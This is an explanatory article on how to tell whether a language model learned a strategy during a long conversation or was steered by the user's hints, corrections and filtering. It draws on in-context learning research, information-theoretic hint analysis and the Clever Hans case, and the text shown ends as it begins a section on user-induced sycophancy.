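# Telling in-context strategy learning apart from user scaffolding in long human-AI collaborations

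## How a model with fixed weights can change during a conversation

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation of it. People use such models for work that runs over dozens of exchanges, such as proving a theorem or repairing a large piece of software, and these collaborations often go badly at first and well later. The model may have learned a better way of working from the earlier exchanges, or the person may have produced the improvement by giving hints, correcting mistakes and choosing which answers to keep. A transcript can look much the same in both cases, so telling them apart usually takes an experiment.

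Suppose a mathematician spends a day with a model on five related problems, each about how large a family of sets can be if it obeys some rule. The conversation runs to 60 turns, a turn being one message from the mathematician and the model's reply. On problems 1 and 2 the model goes straight to a general argument, and both arguments have gaps. While going over the second failure, the mathematician suggests working out small cases before trying to prove anything. The model then solves problems 3, 4 and 5 correctly, although on problem 4 the mathematician discards its first reply and asks for another. That evening the mathematician tells a colleague that the model has learned how to do these problems.

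The mathematician could be right. But nothing inside the model changed that day, so whatever it learned has to be somewhere else.

### What stays fixed and what grows

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training ends before users get the model, and the weights don't change after that. As late as October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed models as largely static and unable to acquire lasting new abilities, and offered a research proposal for changing that. A company may train a later model on old conversations, but that doesn't change the one the mathematician is talking to.

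The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the model as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the text that goes in and a is the answer that comes out. The function keeps no record of earlier calls. A chat product hides this by sending the earlier conversation along with each new message. Write u for the mathematician's messages and a for the model's replies, and the input at turn 45 is

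p₄₅ = (standing instructions, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, u₄₄, a₄₄, u₄₅).

The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software then uses them to draw the reply a₄₅ at random. If the company serves the same model with the same settings all day, the reply at turn 45 can be better than the reply at turn 5 only because the draw was luckier or because the model received different input, a good part of which the mathematician wrote.

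That input is the model's context, all the text it can read when it produces its next output. The context window is the maximum size of that context. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives its size in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The count includes standing instructions, uploaded documents, the output of any programs the model runs, and the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

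In-context learning is researchers' term for a change in a model's performance that comes from material in its context, with no change to its weights. The term spread with a 2020 paper by Brown, Mann and colleagues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on tasks presented in three ways: with an instruction only, with one worked example, or with as many examples as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose without retraining from 64.3% with an instruction only to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many.

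A few dozen trivia questions with answers don't contain the answers to other trivia questions, so the examples presumably showed GPT-3 what kind of reply the test required. Brown and colleagues used their terms in a way that left open whether a model learns a new task from its context or recognises one from its training. The same uncertainty applies to the mathematician's five problems, because many books on problem solving advise trying small cases, and the model had very likely been trained on some of them.

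In-context learning is also lost when the text is removed from the context. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured this on 749 software-engineering tasks in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*. They let a model attempt each task several times with the record of its earlier attempts in the context. The model solved 76.4% of the tasks with that record and 5.3% without it. They then updated the model's weights by training it to reproduce, without the record, what it had done with it, and the trained model solved 51.4%.

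The gap between 76.4% and 5.3% indicates how much difference context can make. It is less informative about the mathematician's claim, because each record came from attempts at the same task that Gou and colleagues then tested, and the model could benefit by reusing a repair that had already worked. The mathematician makes the stronger claim of strategy learning, that the day's work left the model with a better general way of choosing its steps, which would show on new problems without further help.

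### Training as the outer loop, context as the inner loop

Brown and colleagues described the arrangement as two nested loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights a little at a time over an enormous amount of text. Much of that text contains patterns that repeat within a single passage, such as a list of words with their translations, and a model that can use the first few entries will predict the rest better. So training teaches the model, among other things, to use what came earlier. In the inner loop, the model uses the earlier text in its context to produce the next output.

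*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how neural networks combine known parts into new wholes, notes that the inner loop can differ from the outer one in its learning rate, its way of updating, and its built-in biases. Training, the outer loop, is slow and needs many examples, while the inner loop can change a model's behaviour after a single sentence. One remark from the mathematician could therefore, in principle, have improved the rest of the day's work.

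How well the inner loop works depends on what happened in the outer one. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict the output of linear and quadratic functions from examples. They then gave each model up to 20 linear examples, followed by up to 20 quadratic ones, and asked for a quadratic prediction. The more linear examples came first, the worse the prediction was. Quadratic examples improved it, though each one helped less than the one before. The order of training also mattered. Models trained on one kind of function and then the other recovered fastest when the test ended with the kind they had trained on last. Models trained on both kinds in random order throughout were the least robust, which surprised the researchers.

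These are toy models working on pairs of numbers, and Rød and colleagues don't claim that the effect sizes carry over to commercial systems. But the mechanism is relevant to the example, because the two failed arguments are still in the context when the mathematician poses problem 3. They might help the model avoid the same mistake or make it more likely to repeat it, depending partly on what the mathematician wrote about them and partly on habits the model learned in training.

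### When the collaboration outlasts the window

Sixty turns of mathematical conversation might fit into a million tokens, but they might not if the model reasons at length before each reply and runs programs to check its cases. Even when everything fits, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context fills up. People also come back the next day, often to a new conversation.

Products deal with this in several ways, each of which changes the model's context. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive. Some of Anthropic's older models lose the intermediate reasoning from previous turns, so the model can later draw on the argument it presented but not on the false starts that came before it. A mathematician scrolling back through the chat would see none of these changes, and by turn 50 the visible transcript can be quite different from the model's context.

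The usual remedy for a full window is compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this as having the model summarise the conversation, then opening a new window that starts from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but leaves out repetitive program output. The model then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. Anthropic concedes that a summary can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. Who contributed an idea is especially easy to lose. A summary of the mathematician's day might well include "check small cases before attempting a proof" but leave out that the mathematician thought of it.

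Memory files do a similar job over longer periods. The model writes notes to a file outside its context window, and the software brings them back later. When Anthropic had a model play Pokémon, the model kept notes on which attacks worked against which opponents, then read them after each context reset and continued playing. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives developers the same setup. It includes a standing instruction for the model to check its notes before doing anything else and to assume that its context may be lost at any moment.

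According to its manual, Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context and uses two kinds of file to carry notes between sessions. The user writes one kind, and the manual recommends adding to it when the model repeats a mistake or the user retypes a correction from the last session. The model writes the other kind, drawing partly on the user's corrections and preferences, so a note in the model's own words may still hold something the user taught it. Both are plain text that anyone with access can open, change or delete, and the model's notes stay on one machine unless somebody copies them.

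If the weights are fixed and each session starts fresh, anything the model learned on Monday and still uses on Tuesday must be in Tuesday's input. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had software turn each episode of a model's work into short rules in ordinary language, based either on feedback about whether the work succeeded or on corrections, and retrieve those rules for later tasks. They work for a firm called The Memory Company, so they have an interest in the results. Success rates rose as the collection of rules grew, and stayed flat for the same models without it. Claude Sonnet 5 also did better with rules gathered from the work of Mistral Large, a model from another company, than with no rules, and Mistral Large likewise did better with Claude Sonnet 5's rules. The two models share no weights, so the improvement must have come from the rules.

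If text can be read and edited, an investigator can delete a line and see whether performance drops. Compacted conversations can be an exception. OpenAI returns them as an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret, and xAI tells developers to pass its version back unmodified. An investigator can still withhold the whole item and compare performance, but can't find out which part mattered or whether it contains a hint from the user.

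### What the user adds

The mathematician's contribution to those 60 turns is easy to underrate, because much of it doesn't look like help.

- The mathematician chooses each problem and words it, which already settles the notation and often suggests a line of attack.
- A hint gives away part of a solution before the model has found it.
- A correction points to a faulty step, and a good one also shows why the step fails.
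- Even a bare verdict, "yes" or "no", lets the model build on the attempts that worked and drop the others.
- By taking the problems in a certain order, the mathematician can make problem 3 nearly a corollary of what the two of them worked out while repairing problem 2.
- Working routines, such as small cases first and proof second, impose a method that the model might not have followed unprompted.
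- The mathematician decides what to keep, as with the discarded reply on problem 4, which a published account might never mention.

Scaffolding is help that raises performance while it is present, such as hints, corrections, ordering and routines. Filtering is the choice of which attempts to keep, continue or report. Hints can make a model look more capable than it is by doing part of its work. Filtering can have the same effect by hiding failures, even if no single reply got better.

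A further complication is that the mathematician learns too, and only their learning is certain to last beyond the day. By turn 40 they know which phrasings lead to vague answers and where this model tends to make mistakes, so they write better messages.

### What depends on the answer

The next morning, the colleague who heard the good news opens a new conversation and types in a sixth problem. The weights are the same as the day before and the context is empty, so the colleague starts where the mathematician did at turn 1 and may face the same two failures. If the advice about small cases made the difference, the mathematician can send it over in one line, much as the rules in the experiment by Tablan and colleagues passed from one model to another. The mathematician has no such advice to send if the later proofs came out right because the mathematician spotted each error within a minute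 of reading it.

The answer also determines what we can conclude about the model on its own. The score of three problems solved out of five measures the model together with a specialist who was watching closely. Somebody who wants to leave the model running overnight on similar problems needs to know its success rate without the specialist. That rate could be much lower than three in five. It could also be higher than the first two failures suggest, if the model can collect useful notes from its own attempts.

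If the mathematician publishes the three proofs, readers will also want to know who deserves credit for them, and so may a hiring committee or the company that made the model. A human coauthor would expect a large share of the credit for proposing the method, checking every line and sending one proof back to be redone, but not for only typing in the problems.

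## What counts as learning a strategy

The mathematician's claim that the model learned a strategy, a general way of choosing its steps, is true only if four conditions hold.

- The model performs better after the interaction than before it, on problems of similar difficulty.
- The interaction caused the improvement.
- The improvement carries over to transfer problems, which are new problems that the strategy ought to help with and that neither the mathematician nor the model has worked on.
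- The improvement survives when the mathematician stops helping.

None of these requires the model to get better at learning itself, which is the separate matter of in-context meta-learning.

The natural comparison is with a memoryless copy, the same model given the same problem in an empty conversation. Because the weights are fixed, the copy is also the model as it was at turn 1. Write s(x, C) for the probability that the model solves problem x when its context contains the earlier conversation C, and s(x, ∅) for the copy's probability. The gain from the conversation is the average of

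s(x, C) − s(x, ∅)

over a set of problems. If those are transfer problems and the mathematician poses them without comment, a positive gain is evidence for all four conditions together. The gain can be positive even on a day when the record gets worse, because the problems may have become harder faster than the model improved.

To withdraw help, the mathematician only has to add nothing new for the transfer problem, which rules out hints, verdicts, reminders and second tries. The earlier conversation can stay in the context. Whatever the model learned is there, so requiring an empty context would make learning impossible by definition.

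### Improvements of other kinds

A model can show a positive gain without having learned a strategy. Suppose problem 5 follows from an inequality that the mathematician wrote out while repairing problem 2. The model solves problem 5 with the conversation in its context and fails without it, but only because the conversation contains most of the answer. Testing the model on transfer problems where the inequality is useless but small cases are still worth trying would reveal this.

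Facts about the environment are harder to separate from strategies, because they also apply to many tasks. A programming agent that finds out which command runs a project's tests will do better on later tasks in that project. Anthropic's Pokémon-playing model kept notes on such facts. These notes lose their value in a different game or project, whereas a habit like running the tests before changing anything would still be useful.

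Some improvements come mostly from learning the answer format. In Adrian de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), four language models had to judge whether a series of moves would join two pieces of a path through a maze. With no instructions, they averaged 9% accuracy when given two solved examples and 77% when given 100. Guessing yes or no at random would score about 50%, but the scoring counted any reply in the wrong format as an error. De Wynter attributes the worst two-example results partly to replies that the scoring program couldn't read. So much of the gain from 9% probably came from the models learning how to format their answers, and only the part above 50% is evidence that they learned to solve the maze task.

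Elicitation, finally, means bringing out an ability that the model already had. The mathematician's remark about small cases may only have prompted the model to do something it could have done at turn 1. The model can still have learned a strategy in this case, because strategy learning is about what the model comes to use. A student who has read about small cases in a textbook, but starts using them only after a supervisor's remark, has learned something about when to use them. But if the remark only elicited an existing ability, the conversation didn't give the model a new one. To claim that it did, the mathematician would have to show that the memoryless copy doesn't find the strategy even over many attempts, or after a non-mathematical prompt such as "try another approach".

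### From "it failed before" to "it learned"

The colleague will hear a short inference: it failed before, it succeeds now, so it learned. Written out, the inference looks like this.

1. The model's later performance is really better.
2. Extra attempts do not explain the difference.
3. The decisive content of the later solutions did not come from the user.
4. What the model carried over from the earlier problems is a strategy.
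5. Therefore, the model learned a strategy.

Later performance may not be better at all. Suppose the model has the same chance of solving each of the five problems and happens to solve three. The two failures can fall in ten equally likely arrangements, one of which puts both at the start. One in ten such days would therefore produce the mathematician's record without any improvement. The record could also arise because the afternoon problems were easier or the mathematician had become more lenient by then.

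Extra attempts matter on problem 4, where the mathematician discarded the first reply. If that reply was wrong, the record on first replies alone is two failures, a success, a failure and a success, which is much less impressive. A model that solves 40% of problems on the first try will solve 64% if it gets two independent tries and someone picks the correct one.

A hint, a correction or the wording of a problem may have given away the missing step. The premise about the user's content should be read narrowly, though. The model can still have learned the strategy if the mathematician supplied it, since people often learn strategies from teachers. But the learning is in doubt if the mathematician also applied the strategy, say by telling the model which small cases to compute for problem 3 or by pointing out the pattern in them.

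The model may also have carried over an answer, or learned only how this mathematician likes proofs to look. Correct solutions don't rule out these possibilities, because several different lessons could have produced them. The same difficulty arises with lists of examples. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) checks whether the examples fit only one concept, then scores which components of the concept a model has recovered. In the transcript, it would be a good sign if the model worked out small cases on problems 3 to 5 without a reminder, though those cases might still have had no effect on the proof it then wrote.

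If a premise fails, the model may still have learned something, but the mathematician would need another reason to think so, most obviously a measured gain on transfer problems.

### Socrates, the slave boy and ChatGPT

The oldest hard case is in Plato's *Meno* (about 385 BCE). Socrates wants to convince Meno that "research and learning are wholly recollection", in the translation on Perseids, an online collection of classical texts. He shows one of Meno's slaves, an uneducated boy, a square with sides two feet long and asks for the side of a square with twice the area. "Clearly, Socrates, double," the boy replies, but doubling the side would give four times the area. After many more questions, the boy accepts that the side should be the diagonal of the original square. Socrates insists that he only asks questions, and tells Meno to watch for any point where he teaches the boy instead.

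In Plato's Meno, Socrates uses a boy's geometry lesson to support recollection, which is in effect the theory that all teaching is elicitation. Meno could have objected that the lesson is poor evidence for this theory because so much of the content came from Socrates. In the later questions in the Perseids text, Socrates adds a second square to the first, then a third, and asks whether they should fill up the empty space in the corner. "By all means," says the boy. Socrates is drawing the figure that contains the answer, and the boy contributes agreement and some multiplication.

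Whether the boy learned anything depends on what he could do with another shape after Socrates had gone. In *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) took modern participants through the same questions and then asked them to double a square of a different size, and almost 50% failed. According to Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman, in *Socratic dialog is very effective, but only for a few*, some participants who reach the right answer in such a lesson can apply the rule only to the square in the dialogue, while others can double any square.

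Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides, who study mathematics education, gave the problem to ChatGPT-4. The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* reports that they expected it to reproduce Plato's solution, which it could describe in full when they asked about the dialogue. It used algebra instead, and continued to do so when they complained that its answer was only approximate. It produced the diagonal construction after they said they were disappointed not to get an "elegant and exact" answer. That complaint contained no geometry and the model already knew the construction, so this is about as clear a case of elicitation as a conversation can provide.

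They then asked it to double a rectangle while keeping its proportions. It went back to algebra and, under pressure, wrongly claimed that no geometrical solution existed. With a triangle it again began with algebra, and found a correct geometrical solution after more prompting. Marco called this "learner-like", and the two researchers compare it to a student's zone of proximal development, the range of problems a learner can solve with support but not alone. That may fairly describe what the model could do with help, but it isn't strategy learning, because the model returned to algebra with each new shape and the researchers had to prompt it away from algebra each time. The model is old and the exchanges were few, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence about language models in general.

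### Being told, finding out and forgetting

If the user tells a model a strategy, the model still counts as having learned it under the four conditions, provided it goes on to use the strategy on transfer problems without reminders. Discovery also requires that the strategy didn't appear in the user's messages before the model first used it. The mathematician suggested small cases while going over problem 2, so the model at most learned the strategy by instruction.

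Good advice doesn't always help the model that receives it. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models of four sizes play six games, including checkers and poker, against a fixed opponent. Before some matches, they gave the model a written description of the rules and of good strategies. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, did worse with the description in every game, while the models with 14 and 32 billion weights did better with it in most games. Each win rate comes from only 20 matches, so its standard error can be as high as 11 percentage points. The descriptions also mixed strategies with rules, so the larger models may have benefited partly from knowing the games better. Still, the smallest model's results are a reason not to credit sound advice for a success just because the advice came earlier in the transcript.

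Now suppose the model had come up with the strategy of trying small cases by itself, used it on problems 3 to 5, and lost it when the mathematician closed the session without saving any notes. The model did learn the strategy, much as a student who forgets a subject over the summer had learned it in the spring. But the model tries small cases when a particular text is in its context, so the claim that it learned to try them is incomplete unless it names that text, whether that is Monday's conversation or a file of notes that will still be there on Friday.

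### Is in-context learning learning at all?

Researchers disagree about whether anything that happens in a model's context should be called learning. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues describe one camp that attributes in-context learning to memorising vast amounts of data and another that attributes it to a symbolic algorithm. The experiments mostly use lists of solved examples rather than conversations, but they bear on which strategies a model could acquire from its context.

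On the sceptical account, a model picks up a stock of tasks in training, and examples in the context only help it to choose among them. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* describes this as "locating" a concept that the model already has. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, write the idea roughly as

P(r | d, p) ≈ Σ P(r | p, τ) · P(τ | d, p),

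where d is the list of examples, p is a new question, r is the answer, and the sum runs over tasks τ. As examples accumulate, the last factor concentrates on one task, and the model does that task. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, analysed models trained on a mixture of such tasks and concluded that in-context learning is then more about identifying the task than about learning it.

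*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates task recognition from task learning. A model that sees film reviews alongside the words "positive" and "negative" can recognise the task without knowing which label belongs to which review. Task learning means learning a new mapping from the pairs of reviews and labels. Experimenters tell the two apart by changing the labels, as *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) explains. If the labels are random, the model can rely only on recognition, but if they are consistent and meaningless, such as letters or symbols, it has to use the pairs.

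Li and colleagues ran the version with meaningless labels on LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, using customer reviews, film reviews and news stories. With few examples, the largest model scored near chance. With more, its score rose above 80%, and on two of the three datasets it matched the score with ordinary labels. The model is very unlikely to have seen those arbitrary labellings in training, so it wasn't choosing a whole task it had already learned. The researchers then kept the labels and altered the questions by a fixed rule. A general-purpose learner should have been able to learn this task, but the model stayed near or below chance however many examples it saw. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples reached about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing.

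They explain this as composition, in which the model classifies the review as usual and then translates the result into the new label. Success on the full task correlated only modestly (0.34 to 0.42) with success at the translation alone. The case against a general-purpose learner is weaker than the case against pure selection, because the classifier itself barely beat guessing and altering the questions removes the knowledge of English that makes a language model useful. LLaMA2 is also several generations old.

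Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* that success with new labels isn't new learning. They think the model classifies the new item, finds an earlier example it would classify the same way, and copies that example's label. They trained a small model on linear rules with arbitrary labels, and with enough variety in training it could handle labels it had never seen. It failed when they switched to quadratic rules, even though the right labels were in the context. Meta's Llama-3-8B stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing when it had to learn a random rule for sorting items into ten categories, but did far better when it could look up a repeated item.

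These two groups mostly agree about what the models do, but disagree about whether a new combination of familiar steps is a new task. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) avoids this disagreement by distinguishing three cases and proposing a test for each. A robot could choose a bin by a routine it knows, combine known constraints in a new way, or work out a rule from a family that its training left out. Most useful strategies are probably new combinations. For example, any current model can compute small cases, look for a pattern and write a proof by induction, and the mathematician hoped it would learn mainly to do these in the right order.

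A recent theorem blurs the line between inference and learning further. In Wakayama and Suzuki's *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025, each set of examples comes from one of T types of task, such as linear or curved relationships, and from one particular function of that type. The error splits into a part that better training can reduce and a part that even an ideal Bayesian predictor can't avoid. Within the unavoidable part, not knowing the type of task adds at most

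5B² [ ((1 − α)/α) e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) e^(−Ck) ],

where k is the number of examples, B limits the size of the functions' values, α is the prior probability of the true type, and C and D reflect how easily examples tell the types apart. This term shrinks exponentially as examples arrive. What remains is the difficulty of working out the particular function. So a few examples mainly test whether a model can recognise the task, and longer lists test learning within it.

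Wakayama and Suzuki's assumptions fit a conversation poorly. They assume that the list of types is finite, that the test task comes from the same mixture as the training tasks, and that the order of the examples doesn't matter. In the mathematician's day the order matters a great deal, because each correction responds to the reply before it. The bound on what training achieves covers only a simplified network that gives every example equal weight, and the supporting experiments use synthetic regression problems.

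De Wynter starts from a definition in learning theory instead. A learner has learned a task if, with high probability, its error stays below a set limit on examples from any distribution, including distributions unlike the one it learned from. The definition doesn't require the model's weights to change, so in-context learning qualifies in principle. Across nine tasks in artificial symbols, average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful usually associated with in-context learning. The four models' best average accuracy was 94% on spotting a pattern in a string, where deliberately wrong labels capped the possible score at 95%, but only 63% on checking a route through a maze. Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples, and it fell most when the prompt told the models to write out their steps.

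De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is formally learning, but empirically a rather weak kind. He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two smaller models from the same period, allowed one call per answer, and left out reasoning models, which he expects to do better. His standard is also stricter than strategy learning needs, since a strategy only has to help on the problems it suits. But the drop on unfamiliar items is a good reason to choose transfer problems that look unlike the ones in the conversation. If the sixth problem is about another family of sets, a model that has only picked up the look of the earlier proofs might get it right. It would have more trouble with a problem about graphs or number sequences, where trying small cases helps just as much but the earlier proofs offer nothing to copy.

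## Hints, corrections and unintended cues from the user

The effect of a hint depends on how many wrong possibilities it eliminates, and a few words can eliminate nearly all of them. The mathematician's advice about small cases could therefore have been a major contribution, even though it took up only one sentence in a conversation of 60 turns.

### What three bits can do

Suppose a model is equally likely to pick any of eight approaches to a proof, and only one of them works. If it picks the right one, it finishes the proof 80% of the time. Its chance of success without help is 1/8 × 0.8, or 10%. If the user names the right approach, the chance is 80%.

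Singling out one of eight equally likely options takes three bits of information, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A single random letter of the alphabet carries more than that. A vaguer hint that leaves two approaches open carries two bits and gives the model a 40% chance. Each bit doubles the chance of success, so a hint of b bits gives

P(success) = 0.8 × 2ᵇ / 8

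up to b = 3, when only the right approach is left.

The user can supply the same three bits without naming an approach, by replying only "no" each time the model takes a wrong one. If the model doesn't return to rejected approaches, 8 − k remain after k rejections, and the next attempt succeeds with probability 0.8/(8 − k). As k goes from 0 to 7, that probability is 10%, 11%, 13%, 16%, 20%, 27%, 40% and 80%. The seven rejections supply three bits in total, ranging from 0.19 bits for the first to one bit for the seventh.

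The model picked at random from the remaining approaches every time, although on a chart its results would look like slow learning followed by understanding. On a new problem where a different approach works, it would start at 10% again.

A hint can be worth more on a real problem because the possible approaches aren't equally plausible. If the model would pick the right approach only one time in a hundred, a user who names it provides 6.6 bits of information and raises the chance of success from 0.8% to 80%.

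### Ways of helping, from obvious to barely visible

A stated method is the easiest kind of help to find in a transcript. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how such help affected a small model playing a text-based game about household tasks. While training was changing the small model's weights, a larger model wrote short advice that appeared in only some of its prompts. For tasks that involved heating an object, the advice was to use the microwave and not the coffee machine or the stove. On 30 games kept out of training, the small model's success rate at heating tasks was 6.7% without the advice and 40% with it. In the next stretch of training, the rates were 16% and 51%.

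On tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, the model succeeded 4% of the time without advice and 67% with it during that same stretch of training. But the same advice had made almost no difference on 30 games outside training (26.7% without, 30% with). The model's unaided success on lamp tasks outside training was also about 20% before that stretch and 35% after it, so the 4% may come from a few unusually hard games. The result for heating is more trustworthy, but the key piece of advice there is that only the microwave heats things, which is a fact about the game that the model couldn't use anywhere else.

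Corrections are nearly as visible, but readers can easily miss how much information they contain. "Your second step fails" indicates that the answer is wrong, that the trouble is in the second step, and probably that the first step is sound. In one exchange in *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a model chose option C out of four in a question about materials. A teacher model pointed out that the first model had misread a density and asked it to check the values again. The first model then chose B, the right answer. Just ruling out C would have raised the chance of a correct blind guess from one in four to one in three.

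Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, give a scale of hint strength that could help in marking up a transcript. One model worked on competition problems while a tutor model with a reference solution deleted failed reasoning and inserted hints. The weakest hint only named the next goal. Stronger hints added the specific claim to prove, then a method for proving it, then an outline of the whole argument. The strongest carried out the step where the model was stuck.

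A leading question can fall anywhere on that scale and still look like curiosity. If the mathematician asks, "Does this still hold when the family is empty?", the model has good reason to suspect that it doesn't, because people rarely ask this about a correct step. The tutor in the experiment by Mahdavi and colleagues used questions much as Socrates did with the slave boy. Most of the tutor's hints contained two to five questions, based on the errors in the previous attempt and the missing step.

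A warm-up problem can hint at the right approach without mentioning the target problem. The user poses an easier problem whose solution uses that approach, and once the model solves it, the approach is in the context in the model's own words. This happened in a published case about black holes. The user's choice of that warm-up from many possible ones can carry all three bits, though someone reading the transcript would probably credit the model with the idea.

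The same is true of worked examples, especially if the user chooses them after watching the model fail. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, Hell and Thiele (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine problems about small disturbances in modified theories of gravity. The model could use a computer algebra program, and its context contained one of four kinds of help.

| Help in the context | Length in tokens | Problems solved |
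|---|---|---|
| Ten worked examples | 60,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Three of the ten, chosen for breadth | 18,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Three examples tailored to earlier failures | 24,000 | 7 of 9 |
| A general recipe with no examples | 2,000 | 3 of 9 |

Hell and Thiele ran each problem once with each kind of help, so the difference between five and seven solved problems could easily be luck. The individual problems are more informative. With the tailored set, the model solved four problems it had missed with the three broad examples, and missed two it had solved. Three of the four new successes were on problems about a "flat background", a phrase the model had earlier taken to mean an expanding universe and that a note in the tailored set explained. The fourth depended on a technique that the new example demonstrated. In both new failures, the model did not disturb one of the fields, a step shown in the example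 that Hell and Thiele had removed to make room for the new one.

The model's successes followed the contents of the examples quite closely, and the people who wrote the tailored example had already seen the model fail on these nine problems. A fair test of the tailored set would need new problems. The mathematician had likewise just watched two proofs fail on problem 3.

Tone and hesitation are the hardest cues to notice, even for the person giving them. A user who writes "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers is telling the model that those answers are wrong. Writing "Great, go on" after a good step and "Hmm, OK" after a bad one has the same effect. In the example with eight approaches, a "Hmm" that reliably follows a wrong choice gives the model as much information as an open rejection.

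### Helpers who know the answer

People who know the solution to a problem have trouble giving help that doesn't depend on it, and so do models. Liu and colleagues trained small models on science questions, with a teacher model commenting on each wrong answer before the student model tried again. In some runs the teacher could see the correct answer. In most cases, students from those runs did worse when tested without a teacher than students whose teacher couldn't see it.

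Liu and colleagues think some teachers leaked parts of the solution despite instructions not to reveal it. They also suspect the teachers worked backwards from the answer instead of looking for the student's mistake. This is their interpretation of the test scores, not a count of leaks. An exception was chemistry, where a model acting as its own teacher gave better guidance when it had the answer.

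Outright leaks may be fairly rare. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reports that a judging model found leaks in no more than 5% of teachers' replies, and the fewest when the teachers didn't have the answer. But the judge counted only confidential information that made the problem trivial as a leak, so it could have missed a three-bit hint.

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter check for multiple-choice questions about images. Two programs try to pick the right answer without the question or the image. One gets only the answer options, and the other also gets the hint. If the one with the hint is right more often, the hint gives the answer away. "Use the fifth approach" would fail this check. "Look for something that stays the same when you swap two sets" might pass, because it is useful only to someone who can also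 see the problem. The check therefore rules out crude leaks, but a hint that passes can still be effective.

### Clever Hans

Before 1907, many people in Germany believed that a horse named Hans could do arithmetic. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed he had taught him to calculate. In *Clever Hans* (English edition, 1911), Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that showed what the horse was doing.

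Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know both. Hans gave the right sum 3 times out of 31, compared with 29 out of 31 when the questioners knew the result.

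Pfungst then tried to find out how Hans was getting the answers. He fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials where he couldn't see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 where he could. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and noticed that he leaned forward slightly after asking a question and jerked his head up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

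As a final check, Pfungst produced the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

Weaker precautions had misled earlier observers. When von Osten supplied smaller blinders, it was unclear in about a third of the trials whether Hans could see the questioner, and Hans was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that he didn't need visual cues. In a test on calendar dates, the questioner didn't know the answers but Hans's keeper, who was standing nearby, did, and Hans got 4 out of 14 right.

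Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that when people prompt a model repeatedly until it gets something right, the model can be guessing while the person, who knows the answer, steers it, perhaps without meaning to. He suggests asking whether a person or a program writes the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only tell the model to try again. These questions are still useful to ask about a transcript, although his broader claim that language models retrieve and don't reason relied on tests of GPT-4 and earlier models and has not held up well.

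Pfungst's experiments can also be adapted to these conversations. Someone who can't tell good proofs from bad ones can run the conversation, so that the user has no knowledge to pass on. The user can write every message in advance, so that "Please check your argument" follows right and wrong replies alike. The user can also plant a false cue, and a model that adopts it is following the user. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) does this with a maths problem that comes with a wrong number, which the user's message attributes to a "previous verified calculation".

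The comparison with Hans has a limit. Hans tapped steadily and only needed to know when to stop, which a tiny movement could convey. A ten-page proof contains far more information than anybody could convey by saying "Hmm" at the right moments. If the mathematician couldn't have written the proof of problem 5, much of it must have come from the model. But choosing among a few approaches requires so little information that the choice could have come from the mathematician.

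### When the user is wrong

Users also give false cues by accident. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* with 60 people who had little experience with chatbots. Participants worked alone to rank items by importance in imaginary survival situations, then discussed their rankings with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and submitted final versions. The model didn't have the experts' rankings.

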